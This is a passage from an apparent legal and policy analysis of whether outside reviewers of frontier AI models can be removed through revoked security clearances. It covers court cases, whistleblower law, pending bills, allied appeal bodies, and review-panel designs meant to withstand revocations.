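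The position follows fairly directly from *Lee*, even if these examples make it sound extreme. If the Constitution gives the president control of secrets, and judges have no workable standard for reviewing a decision about one person, a bad motive does not create one. The government can also argue that the trial judges' distinction puts form above substance. Under that distinction, courts could review a revocation if the president cited the "national interest" but not if he wrote "I find this person a risk to national security," even if the motive and evidence were the same.

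A defender of this position could add that voters, Congress and criminal law still restrain a president who takes bribes or discriminates. But those remedies would be slow and would not restore a reviewer's access, and the president's supporters in Congress might not want to act.

#### The lawyers' position

Paul Clement, who represented the four firms, said the government had not defended the suspensions on their merits. He gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance on 12 February 2025 after an exhaustive individual process and lost it weeks later along with everyone else at the firm. Some of the firm's staff were about to serve as military reserve officers. Clement mocked the idea that Trump had personally weighed all 13 adjudicative guidelines for each of them.

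He also cited the case of the firm Paul Weiss to argue against the security rationale. In the week between Trump's order against the firm and the deal that ended it, the firm had done nothing to make its lawyers more trustworthy with secrets. This is strong evidence of motive, but it depends on the bargain having been unusually public.

The lawyers reply more broadly that the government's rule would let a president retaliate against any critic who needs classified information, as long as he did it by revoking the critic's clearance. The Knight Institute argues in its brief that such revocations would discourage lawyers from taking politically sensitive cases and leave clients without counsel in national security disputes. The same reasoning applies to an AI expert deciding whether to report that a model is unsafe.

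Clement distinguished *Lee* as concerning specific individuals, not the entire staff of several firms. This may be the easiest way for the judges to rule for the firms, but it would not help Zaid, whom Trump singled out by name, or a lone reviewer. Both need the court to accept Ali's reasoning that judges may intervene when nobody has assessed the person.

#### What the court might do

The panel consists of Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, whom President Obama appointed, and Rao, a Trump appointee who later voted against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that the government made little progress at the argument. That probably favours the firms on contracts and building access, but the outcome on clearances is less certain because all three judges asked about the trial courts'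 decision to restore them.

As a compromise, a court could find the suspensions unlawful but send them back for individual assessments instead of restoring access. A reviewer would then have to wait while the agency that had removed her decided whether to take her back.

Only the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can overrule *Lee*. Even if the panel ruled entirely for Zaid, agencies would probably remain free to revoke a critic's clearance after an individual assessment, without a judge asking whether the assessment was honest.

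### Rulings from two other appeals courts

In *Shiba v. Mullin*, a homeland security worker claimed that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, also ruled against him, but on different grounds. It does not regard the Egan rule as a limit on jurisdiction, Bloomberg Law reported.

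The change mainly affects procedure. A court must consider a limit on its jurisdiction even if neither side raises it, but the government can usually forfeit other limits by not raising them in time. The government is unlikely to forget the Egan rule, so a reviewer would gain little in practice. But people can often sue federal agencies where they live, so a reviewer in Chicago might sue there rather than in Washington to avoid *Lee*, especially if an official had admitted to retaliation.

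In July 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let intelligence officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired the officers because of their assignments on diversity and accessibility. Walker (2026), in *Trump Administration Suffers Major Court Blow* on the celebrity news site RadarOnline, reports that there were 19 officers and that the court found the agencies had probably denied them due process.

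This shows that judges will sometimes require fair procedure even inside intelligence agencies. It does not obviously extend to clearances, since *Lee* distinguishes the power to dismiss staff from the president's control of secrets. An outside consultant may also have no right to appeal her dismissal. The officers won a chance to appeal but not reinstatement, and the government has asked the full Fourth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. It is unclear whether the court has agreed.

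### Why a reviewer could win and still miss the review

Zaid won, but his case took far longer than the 30-day testing window under Executive Order 14409. The dates come from Ali's opinion, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* and reports of the appeal:

| Date | Event | Days since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2025 | Trump signs the memorandum | 0 |
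| 5 May 2025 | Zaid sues | 44 |
| 21 May 2025 | He asks for a preliminary injunction | 60 |
| 27 June 2025 | Ali holds a hearing | 97 |
| 23 December 2025 | Ali rules for Zaid | 276 |
| 13 January 2026 | The injunction takes effect | 297 |
| 14 May 2026 | The D.C. Circuit hears the appeal | 418 |

The ruling came after 276 days, about nine times the 30-day testing window. Zaid caused some of the delay by waiting two months to ask for an injunction, but the injunction still took effect 237 days after his request. The hearing came 37 days after the request, so a reviewer who filed on the first day of testing and moved at the same pace would still have been waiting for a hearing when the testing ended. Ali also gave the government 21 days to consider an appeal before his order took effect, which would use up most of a 30-day window.

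The law firms' cases moved faster. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025 and won on 2 May, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A reviewer who sued on the first day of testing and won as quickly would get her judgment on day 52, about three weeks too late. She would also need lawyers ready to file at once, and evidence of retaliation as plain as an executive order naming her employer.

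A judge can act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a fuller hearing. WilmerHale got a same-day order protecting its contracts and access to buildings, but Judge Leon did not extend it to clearances. A judge facing an individual revocation would have more reason for caution than he did. A reviewer could cite the later judgments and might do better than WilmerHale, at least if the agency had not assessed her individually. If the D.C. Circuit sides with the government, she would lose that chance in Washington.

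Even if she won on day 20, the agency could treat her clearance as valid and then decide that the remaining tests did not require her help. Without a need to know, she still could not open the results. Zaid's injunction covered denials of access as well as revocations, but only those made under the March memorandum, so an order written the same way would not cover a separate decision about staffing a test.

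A late victory could still restore her eligibility to review the next model, clear her name with other agencies and make officials more careful about what they say in public. She would benefit most if she reviewed models regularly. But the first model might already be on sale, and the agency would not have to invite her to test the next one.

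## Laws and appeal bodies that could protect a reviewer's clearance

A reviewer who can't count on a judge may get some protection from a statute, an inspector general or an appeal panel. US law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing. The ban covers more outside experts and more kinds of report than one might expect. However, the executive branch enforces it, and it probably does not bind the president.

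### The ban on retaliation

In 2014, Congress added 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), which forbids agency officials to take, recommend or threaten action against a person's clearance or access because she made a protected disclosure. It also forbids them to retaliate by failing to act, such as by leaving a renewal unprocessed.

The section defines access decisions to include decisions about whether someone has a need to know. An agency that removed a reviewer from a test to punish a protected disclosure would therefore probably break the law even if it left her clearance unchanged. Executive Order 12968 otherwise makes the agency's judgment of need conclusive.

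#### Which reviewers it covers

Since 2018 the ban has covered employees of an agency's contractors and grantees as well as its own staff. A researcher who tests models under her university's contract or grant is clearly covered.

A self-employed consultant's protection is less certain. The law refers to an employee of a "personal services contractor", which literally means someone who works for the consultant. Congress probably meant to include the consultant too, since these contractors rarely have employees.

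The law does not mention unpaid advisers. Its definition of "employee" *includes* contractors' staff, and that wording means it could cover others too. An adviser formally appointed to a government post would have a better claim than one who only attended meetings. An unpaid adviser would be wise to settle her status with the agency in writing before she reports anything unwelcome.

#### Whether a critical report is a protected disclosure

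A critical technical report can be a protected disclosure, depending on who receives it and what it shows. The reviewer can give it to a supervisor in her chain of command, an agency official responsible for the subject, the agency head, the Director of National Intelligence or an inspector general. She must reasonably believe the report shows a violation of law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

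Suppose a reviewer tells the NSA official in charge of the classified benchmark that a model can shut down hospital networks and that the agency's threshold would miss it. She has gone to the right person and can reasonably say that her report shows a specific danger to the public. A report that the benchmark's scores vary too much between runs would be harder to protect. It might show mismanagement, especially since Congress removed the word "gross" before "mismanagement" in 2022, but the agency could call it an ordinary technical disagreement. The law would probably not cover a report that only criticised a company's testing methods, unless it also showed a danger or a violation.

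The whistleblower law protects disclosures that people make in the normal course of their duties, so the agency could not object that writing critical reports was a reviewer's job. Under the free speech rule in *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, by contrast, such reports might have no protection. But the whistleblower law doesn't protect a newspaper article, a conference talk or a warning to another testing group. A reviewer who wants both whistleblower and free speech protection would have to report a danger internally before writing about it publicly, and then show that officials punished her for the internal report.

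#### Who decides, and what she can recover

A reviewer has 90 days to appeal to the agency that acted against her. An inspector general investigates and reports to the agency head, normally within 180 days. The agency must find in her favour if her disclosure contributed to its decision, unless it shows that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without it. Unlike judges under the Egan rule, the agency therefore has to consider motive. But it must give the "utmost deference" to its own assessment of the security threat, so the officials she accuses have a considerable advantage.

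If the reviewer wins, the agency must return her as nearly as practicable to her former position. It can also give her back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. If she loses, she can appeal within 60 days to the Director of National Intelligence, who must tell the congressional intelligence committees about any order in the case. The statute gives her no right to go to court.

A suspension would hurt a reviewer more in a 30-day testing window. She cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year while the agency investigates, and the agency head can extend that period by certifying an imminent harm to national security. An agency could suspend her on the first day of testing and clear her ten months later without her ever being able to appeal.

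The ban on retaliation applies to "agency personnel", a term that does not naturally include the president, and the law makes the president responsible for enforcing it. If a presidential memorandum named a reviewer, the officials who carried it out could say that they had no retaliatory motive of their own. The reviewer could answer that the law covers anyone who takes part in a retaliatory decision. A court probably would not settle this dispute, because the law does not authorise judicial review.

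### Review by inspectors general

In 2012, President Obama had issued a similar ban in Presidential Policy Directive 19. According to *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the federal inspectors general's website, a person who believes an agency restricted her access in reprisal can complain to that agency's inspector general. A later president could withdraw the directive without asking Congress, but the 2014 statute would remain.

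The directive also created a second stage, which Congress later wrote into law. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General external review panel* provision lets a person who has exhausted her agency's process ask the inspector general of the intelligence community to convene a panel of inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency reconsider her eligibility, but the agency head decides whether to do so. These panels can review clearance cases from agencies outside the intelligence community, so a reviewer whom the Commerce Department had cleared to work with CAISI could request one.

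Few people who request a panel seem to get a result. No panel issued a determination between October 2024 and March 2025, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). In that period the office received ten new requests and closed three, and it had 27 in initial assessment. It sent one case back to an agency's inspector general. It sent another to a different inspector general because it had carried out the original investigation itself.

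If the office closed three requests every six months, it would need four and a half years to close 27, even if no more arrived. The period was unusual because the inspector general left in January 2025 and the office said it lacked the resources for all its work. The count also includes other kinds of reprisal besides clearance cases. Still, a reviewer could hardly expect a panel to rule before a developer released the model.

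The office also handles "urgent concerns", a process through which employees and contractors' staff can report serious problems in intelligence work to Congress. The law excludes a "difference of opinion concerning public policy matters", and an agency would probably classify a dispute about where to set an AI threshold as one. During the same six months the office received three urgent concern allegations. It found that two met the definition but did not appear credible, and that the person who made the third had not meant to file an urgent concern.

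The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the inspector general, who works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These safeguards are useful against a vindictive supervisor, whom a more senior official may be willing to overrule, but they are much weaker when the most senior officials give the order.

### Warner's bill against political revocations

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has tried since Trump's first term to ban political revocations. Early on he filed an amendment to a defence spending bill, according to Graham's *Warner bill would prohibit President Trump from revoking security clearances*. In 2019 he and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) lists as dead after its referral to committee.

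Senators Warner and Collins reintroduced their bill on 5 June 2025 as the Integrity in Security Clearance Determinations Act. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner & Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Transparent Standards* (2025) says the bill is meant to base clearance decisions on published criteria and prevent political abuse. The full text, the U.S. Senate's *To protect integrity, fairness, and objectivity in decisions*, would forbid agencies to retaliate for political activities or beliefs, or to violate a person's constitutional rights, when deciding eligibility for a clearance. The bill could therefore protect a reviewer who writes a critical newspaper article, which the whistleblower law does not do.

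The bill expressly covers experts and consultants, as well as lawyers who represent cleared people, so an unpaid expert adviser would have a much better claim to protection than she has now. Executive Order 12968 provides for written reasons, documents and a chance to appear in person. The bill would make these statutory rights, and she could normally question witnesses too. Each of these rights has an exception for national security.

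At least three employees of the agency that revoked a reviewer's clearance would hear her appeal, and they could restore the clearance and award her up to $300,000. If they ruled against her, she could appeal to a second panel of three people chosen by the Director of National Intelligence. That panel could order a new hearing but could not tell the agency what to decide. The director could personally overturn the panel's decision within 30 days.

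Each stage could take 180 days on average, so an appeal through both would take about a year before any new hearing began. The bill would allow appeals only of denials and revocations, so a reviewer could not appeal under it if the agency suspended her clearance, or left it in place but decided that she had no need to know.

#### What the bill would do to a presidential memorandum

The most relevant clause would make published procedures the only way to decide who has access to classified information. The president would still write those procedures, but would have to publish any change 30 days before it took effect. A memorandum that revoked a reviewer's clearance overnight, without reasons or a hearing, would seem to violate this rule.

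However, the bill preserves agency heads' existing power to bypass the ordinary procedures when they decide that national security requires it. A president who wanted to remove a reviewer could have the agency head use that power, though the agency head would still have to make a national security determination. President Trump avoided making one in March 2025 by citing only the "national interest".

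PolicySoup's *S. 1959 (119th)* lists the bill as still in the Intelligence Committee. Dave Min and 11 other Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act* (2025) that June. It would also amend the rules on ending a person's eligibility. The House sent it to the Oversight Committee.

In May 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected Senator Ron Wyden's proposed changes to the whistleblower laws by nine votes to eight while considering the annual intelligence bill, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). All nine Republicans voted no, including Collins. She may have objected to other parts of the amendment, so the vote does not show that she has abandoned her own bill. But the committee's summary of the intelligence bill lists no ban on political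 revocations.

### Whether Congress can limit the president

*Egan* left room for Congress to let judges review clearance decisions, if it did so specifically. Warner's bill specifically addresses clearances but doesn't provide for court review, so a judge could read it as creating new rights only within the executive branch. The existing whistleblower law is even less helpful, because it expressly provides that nothing in it permits judicial review. If Congress wants judges to enforce a ban on political revocations, it should say so in the statute.

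The constitutional objection that Congress cannot make the president share secrets with someone he distrusts would then become harder to avoid. A law that lets an outside judge overrule the president could force him to give a reviewer access even if he believes the reviewer will leak, and nobody can undo a leak.

Congress has nevertheless regulated clearances for decades. For example, it requires agencies to accept one another's background investigations and generally bars them from clearing people who use illegal drugs. Supporters of the objection can reply that a law forbidding a clearance is less intrusive than one forcing the president to grant it.

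A ban on retaliation falls between these cases. It rules out only one kind of reason for excluding a reviewer and doesn't require the president to trust anyone. He can still exclude a reviewer for hidden foreign payments or careless handling of documents. In *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. That doesn't guarantee that Congress would win, but a reviewer protected by a clear statute would be much better placed than one relying on the First Amendment alone.

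Courts would probably accept a law requiring reasons and a hearing more readily than one letting a judge order access to a particular document. Warner's bill avoids most of this difficulty by leaving the final decision to the director, which makes the bill easier to defend but less useful to the reviewer.

### Clearance rules in pending AI bills

In July 2026 Warner introduced a bill that would give the executive branch a new way to remove AI experts. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to decide which capabilities pose a serious risk and how to test for them. The commerce secretary would appoint outside experts to the board, including some with no ties to developers, and sponsor every member for a top-secret clearance.

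The board would have to remove a member if the authorities denied her a clearance or if the secretary decided that she "should be restricted" from classified information. The bill gives no standard for the secretary's decision and no appeal. The secretary must first consider the question within 60 days of the member's appointment, which suggests that the drafters had an initial check in mind, but the removal clause has no time limit. A secretary who disliked the member's findings two years later could try to use it. Otherwise the bill provides for removal only if a member breaks the conflict-of-interest policy.

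If the secretary removed a member, the board's chair would nominate a replacement, from the same category of expert where practicable, and a majority of members would have to agree. The secretary therefore could not replace a critic with an ally without the board's agreement.

The bill would also benefit reviewers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their models at least 21 days before release, and qualified independent experts could use an NSA test-bed. The NSA could limit what these experts published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information, which would protect findings better than the present arrangements do. Congress could keep these benefits while either letting unclassified parts of the board's work continue without a clearance or requiring the secretary to justify a removal to someone independent. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act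 of 2026* lists the bill as introduced, with no further action.

The annual intelligence bill would open a similar test-bed to academic and private researchers. In its report, the Senate committee also favours faster clearances, or one-time access, for leading AI researchers so that they can help with foreign threats. This is sensible because the government needs their skills, but it would increase the number of experts who could lose a clearance without adding a ban on political revocation.

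Senator Ted Cruz blocked another of Warner's AI bills in September 2026 by objecting to a request for unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Any of these bills not enacted by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Appeal bodies in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

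Three close US allies let someone outside the vetting agency examine a clearance decision. They differ in how much weight the result carries:

| Body | Who can use it | Does its decision bind the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | People who lose a government job, promotion or contract because of a clearance denial | No, it makes recommendations |
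| Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal | People with an adverse assessment from the domestic security service, ASIO | Largely, because its findings replace the assessment |
| UK's Security Vetting Appeals Panel | Existing staff and contractors who have used up their internal appeals | No, it advises the head of the department |

The Canadian agency can see classified material when it investigates a complaint, and it can give the complainant a report. Like its predecessor, it can only recommend that someone get a clearance. The predecessor recommended one for Robert Thomson, but the responsible deputy minister refused. Thomson went to court, and in 1992 Canada's Supreme Court let the refusal stand because the recommendation wasn't binding. A contractor who reviewed AI models could use this system, but an unpaid adviser who lost no job or contract might not qualify.

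Australia's tribunal has more power. When it disagrees with an adverse assessment, agencies must treat its findings as superseding ASIO's. ASIO also can't issue another assessment that contradicts those findings unless it has new facts, or evidence that was unavailable during the review. By contrast, the US injunction that restored the lawyer Mark Zaid's access left agencies free to seek revocation again on other grounds.

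The protection has two gaps. A minister can certify that some evidence is too sensitive for the applicant or her lawyer to hear, so she may have to answer a case she has not seen. And most Australian clearances are decided by a vetting agency in the defence department. If it refuses one without an adverse assessment from ASIO, the tribunal generally has no role.

Britain's panel hears cases after a department has rejected an internal appeal, then makes a recommendation to the department's head. Job applicants cannot use it. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department, so an expert already cleared to work there could probably use the panel. Intelligence agency staff take their cases to a separate tribunal.

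A non-binding recommendation can still help, because a department head who rejects it has to overrule an independent body that has seen the secret evidence, instead of agreeing with the security staff. This works best where officials care about the embarrassment of overruling that body. President Trump's revocations were public and deliberate, so a recommendation alone would probably not have changed his mind.

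The Australian model would be difficult to copy in the United States. In Australia and the other two countries, legislation can restrict the executive's inherited powers, so a tribunal doesn't have to overcome the argument that the constitution gives the head of government control of secrets. An American tribunal with the same authority would face that argument as soon as it ruled against a president.

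### What would help a reviewer named in a presidential memorandum

The whistleblower law would have been little help to Vinh Nguyen, an NSA data scientist. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, revoked his clearance, by her account at President Trump's direction. The accusation against him concerned his work in 2016, not a disclosure he had made. Even if he could have cited a disclosure, his final appeal would have gone to Gabbard.

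Warner's bill might have changed the result for the NSA employee, but it does not specify which agency is responsible when the Director of National Intelligence orders the revocation of a clearance held by another agency's employee. If the NSA counted as the revoking agency, a panel of its own employees would have heard his appeal, and its acting director had already tried to save him. Gabbard would have had no obvious way to appeal a decision in his favour, because only the person who lost the clearance could take the case to her panel. If her office counted as the revoking agency, her own staff would have heard the appeal.

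An AI reviewer would have less chance of regaining her access if a presidential memorandum ended it because of a critical newspaper article. Existing US law probably would not restore it. The article would not be a protected disclosure, and an inspector general's panel could only make a recommendation to an agency head who works for the president. Under Warner's bill, she would have a strong argument that the memorandum was unlawful, but an agency panel would have to defy the president to act on that argument.

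The bill would probably change the outcome if it were strengthened to let her go to court, cover suspensions and need-to-know decisions, and adopt Australia's rule against repeating a rejected accusation without new evidence. It would also have to address her access during the months before a ruling. Present law directs the executive to let whistleblowers keep their government employment while they appeal, where practicable, but it does not preserve their access to classified information. Congress could let a judge restore access provisionally when an agency has identified no security concern about the individual. If the agency did have such a concern, the judge would have to weigh the risk of a leak against the loss of the review, and many judges would probably deny her access until the case ended.

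## Ways to organise AI review so that one revocation cannot stop it

An appeal that takes a year ends too late to help a 30-day review. It may be more practical to organise the review so that it can continue when a reviewer loses access. The more this is possible, the weaker the premise that nobody outside executive control can carry out the same review. That premise is close to right for classified tests, but only partly because of secrecy. It also depends on who employs the reviewers, who replaces them and what they may publish.

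### What reviewers can do without a clearance

Auditors can examine a company's secrets in depth under confidentiality agreements alone. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the result deserves:

| Level | Duration | What auditors typically see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
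| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the model's internals, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sustained deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, records and staff | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

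Brundage and colleagues mention clearances only at AAL-4, where they say auditors may need them. An audit at that level might have to convince rival governments that neither is cheating. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult, so it remains to be shown that full access can work under confidentiality alone. An AAL-1 audit might take three weeks and could fit into the 30-day testing window. Auditors would need to start an AAL-2 audit months earlier.

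Developers can protect their secrets during such work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence think tank. It distinguishes three types of access: from the outside only, with a partial view of the model's internals, and with a full view that includes its weights and training data. It then matches each type to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks, and to safeguards against them.

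If a university team needs to examine a model's weights, for example, the developer could let the team work in a computing environment that blocks copying, log every session and have the team's credentials expire when the work ends. The contract could require the team to destroy its data. Permission to alter the weights is the riskiest access in this scheme, so the developer might confine changes to an isolated copy.

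One of Hurel and colleagues' safeguards is to vary access by an evaluator's "clearance or scope of evaluation", so a developer could limit an evaluation team to a defined task without asking the government to vet anyone. They base their risk ratings largely on expert judgement, and Google supported the project. They leave out government evaluators, so their safeguards are meant to protect a company's secrets rather than the state's.

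With these controls, an expert who loses her clearance can still do serious work on the same model. The controls take time and money, and they can't stop her from remembering what she saw. Officials could get round them by pressuring developers that want government contracts. They could also use export controls, which, as Brundage and colleagues note, may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

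### Keeping the classified part small

A review body can also require clearances only for the part of a report that needs them. Most members would test the model with unclassified material and publish a main report, while a few cleared members would put anything that depends on secrets into an annex. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar split for the government's own testing. Officials would keep their attack tests classified but publish a test of computing power or capability so that developers know whether the government is reviewing their models.

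This design weakens the premise that only cleared people can see the decisive evidence, and it gives the public a partial substitute for a classified report. But it also creates a security risk, because a careless main report could reveal what is in the annex. If the main report named the one defence that a model couldn't beat, for instance, attackers could infer that the model had beaten the others. Separating the main report from the annex also takes time.

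The most obvious way for the government to get round these arrangements is to classify more information. Executive Order 13526 (2009), which sets the general rules on classification, covers information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Officials could therefore classify tests they had paid for, but ordinarily not a university's own tests of a public product, so the main report is safer if no agency funds it. Cleared members may also have to submit their writing to an agency before publication. This could delay the main report, so it would help if uncleared members drafted it.

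### Counting revocations on a nine-member panel

Suppose nine experts review a model, and all nine need clearances because the whole report draws on classified tests. The panel decides by majority and needs at least seven members to report. Five think the model is dangerous and four do not. Officials who dislike that finding can block it by revoking the clearance of one of the five, which leaves a 4–4 tie. Revoking a second clearance from that group reverses the finding to 3–4, and the panel still has the seven members it needs. Any third revocation prevents the panel from reporting because only six members remain.

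On a second panel of nine, only three members have clearances. These three write a classified annex, which requires at least two of them to complete. All nine vote on the main report using unclassified evidence, and a member who loses her clearance can still vote on it.

| Number of revocations needed | Panel with all nine cleared | Second panel's main report | Second panel's annex |
|---|---|---|---|
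| To stop it | 3 | No number is enough | 2 |
| To remove a narrow finding of danger | 1 (5–4 becomes 4–4) | No number is enough | 1 (2–1 becomes 1–1) |
| To reverse a narrow finding of danger | 2 (5–4 becomes 3–4) | No number is enough | Impossible, because the second revocation stops the annex |

The second panel's main report is much safer, but its annex is easier to stop than the first panel's report. The panel could fix this by having more cleared members than it needs. If five members had clearances and any two could finish the annex, officials would have to revoke four clearances to stop it. However, two more people would know the secrets.

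A wide majority protects a finding too. If six of the nine fully cleared members think the model is dangerous, revoking the clearances of two of them still leaves a 4–3 majority. A third revocation would leave the panel without a quorum, which would stop the report but not reverse the finding. A lower quorum would make the report harder to stop but its finding easier to reverse. If the panel needed only five members, officials could remove four of the six and leave a 2–3 vote the other way. Requiring the report to give the vote as it stood before any removal would make such a change visible.

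These numbers matter most when officials want to remove one or two critics quietly. But a president could revoke all nine clearances in one order, much as Trump did with the law firms. Even then, the second panel could publish its main report and explain in it why the annex was missing.

### Dangers that only classified knowledge can settle

The main report might leave out the most important question. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that any vetting of frontier models must involve agencies whose classified information could bear on whether a model is safe to release. An uncleared team might find errors in a model's design for a nuclear device, but if it found none, it probably couldn't tell whether the device would work.

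This objection rules out relying on an uncleared panel for such questions. It also rules out declaring a model safe in these respects on unclassified evidence alone, because people with classified knowledge might know of risks that this evidence doesn't show. But it does not rule out an unclassified finding that a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack.

The objection also doesn't apply to everything that is too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity even the test questions and answers may need protection. Auditors can often protect them through confidentiality rules, without clearances.

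Some reviewers must see classified material to answer the remaining questions, and the executive will keep some control over who those reviewers are. Other designs can make it harder to use that control against one person.

### Federally funded research centres

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes moving the classified testing under Executive Order 14409 from the NSA to federally funded research and development centres, which are institutes that universities or non-profits usually run with government money. The NSA's director helps to write the benchmark and also decides which models are covered, and the memo argues that no outsider can therefore catch errors. The memo names four such centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

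When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would run the classified tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. It would then send its sponsoring agency a classified report with one of three findings for each standard: the model exceeded the threshold, it did not, or the result was undetermined. The NSA director would make the final decision. This arrangement follows the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test the service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

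The memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At its initial estimate of 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the running costs would be about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The memo offers these rough figures as a starting point until the Pentagon and the centres make a formal estimate. It also says that coordination between agencies would take extra time, which could be a problem in a 30-day window.

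#### Whether the centres would be independent

The centres would be largely independent of developers, because federal agencies fund them and their contracts restrict outside work. They would be much less independent of the executive, because all four have sponsors among the agencies that the order put in charge of the testing. The NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

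A centre must fully disclose its activities to its sponsor, and the sponsor influences how much work the centre gets. An agency could decide that a scientist no longer has a need to know, or send the next model to a centre with more agreeable staff. The Federation of American Scientists memo says the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but describes them as a significant improvement on the present arrangement.

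That seems right for a single revocation. The memo suggests 20 to 30 staff years of effort for evaluations, so a centre that lost one scientist could probably assign a colleague who already had a clearance. The centre's report would also be a record outside the NSA director's office. If the director overruled a finding that a model exceeded the threshold, an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask to see the report. But the public might never learn of the disagreement, because the report would be classified.

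The proposal therefore weakens the premise that a particular reviewer cannot be replaced, but not the premise that any replacement would be under executive control.

### More than one sponsor

If the NSA and the Energy Department both sponsored a reviewer, she could lose one sponsor and carry on with the other. The scientists of JASON twice survived a break with one Pentagon office because another part of the government wanted their work. A sponsor could also be civilian. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre under the Commerce Department that would evaluate AI models, among other tasks. The proposal describes the centre as "independent of commercial interests", but that would not make it independent of the department.

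A second sponsor would help most if an agency stopped asking for the reviewer's advice without revoking her clearance. It would help much less after a formal revocation, because other agencies can normally see one. The new sponsor would also need material of its own to show her. The Energy Department could ask her to test a model against its knowledge of nuclear weapons, but it probably could not show her the NSA's benchmark without the NSA's agreement. Each extra sponsor adds people and places that could leak secrets, and a president can give every sponsor the same instruction.

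Congress looks like a better sponsor because it does not answer to the president, but the executive could still revoke the clearances of the technical staff Congress would need to judge an AI model. The executive revoked the clearances of at least two congressional employees in 2025. Members of Congress don't need clearances themselves, because they receive classified information by virtue of their office.

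Congress could keep paying a reviewer who had lost her clearance to work on unclassified evidence, and its members could question officials about the classified evidence. This arrangement would protect her job better than an agency sponsor could, but it would not restore her access to the test results.

### Choosing and replacing reviewers

An agency that removes a critic gains much less if it can't choose the replacement. A review body could choose replacements itself, as JASON does, which would weaken the premise that there is no substitute outside the executive's control. But a background investigation for a top-secret clearance takes well over 30 days on average, so the body would have to get its alternates cleared before testing began and decide the order in which they would step in.

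Officials could respond by refusing to clear any alternate they disliked. A rule that lets the body continue with an empty seat would limit the damage, but only until the body lost its quorum, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has done.

The European Union (EU) lets its executive choose the experts but sets rules for the selection. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026, mainly to advise on general-purpose AI models. They serve renewable two-year terms and can issue formal alerts about systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel must have at least one expert from each member state and no more than three from any country. At least 80% must come from the EU and a few closely associated countries.

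Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that the experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The Commission also publishes their declarations of interest.

With 60 members, the panel would usually be able to keep working after losing one, unless she was the only expert on a particular danger. The nationality limits also make it harder to fill the panel with one government's allies. But the conflict-of-interest rules protect the panel from industry, not from the Commission. The Commission can decline to renew a critic's term after two years without accusing her of anything, so she may write more cautiously in the second year.

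A single longer term would remove that pressure, but the field changes so fast that the experts' knowledge might go out of date. A US panel could copy the size and the public declarations for its unclassified work, but clearing 60 people for a classified annex would be slow and would expose the secrets to far more people than necessary.

### Publishing every removal

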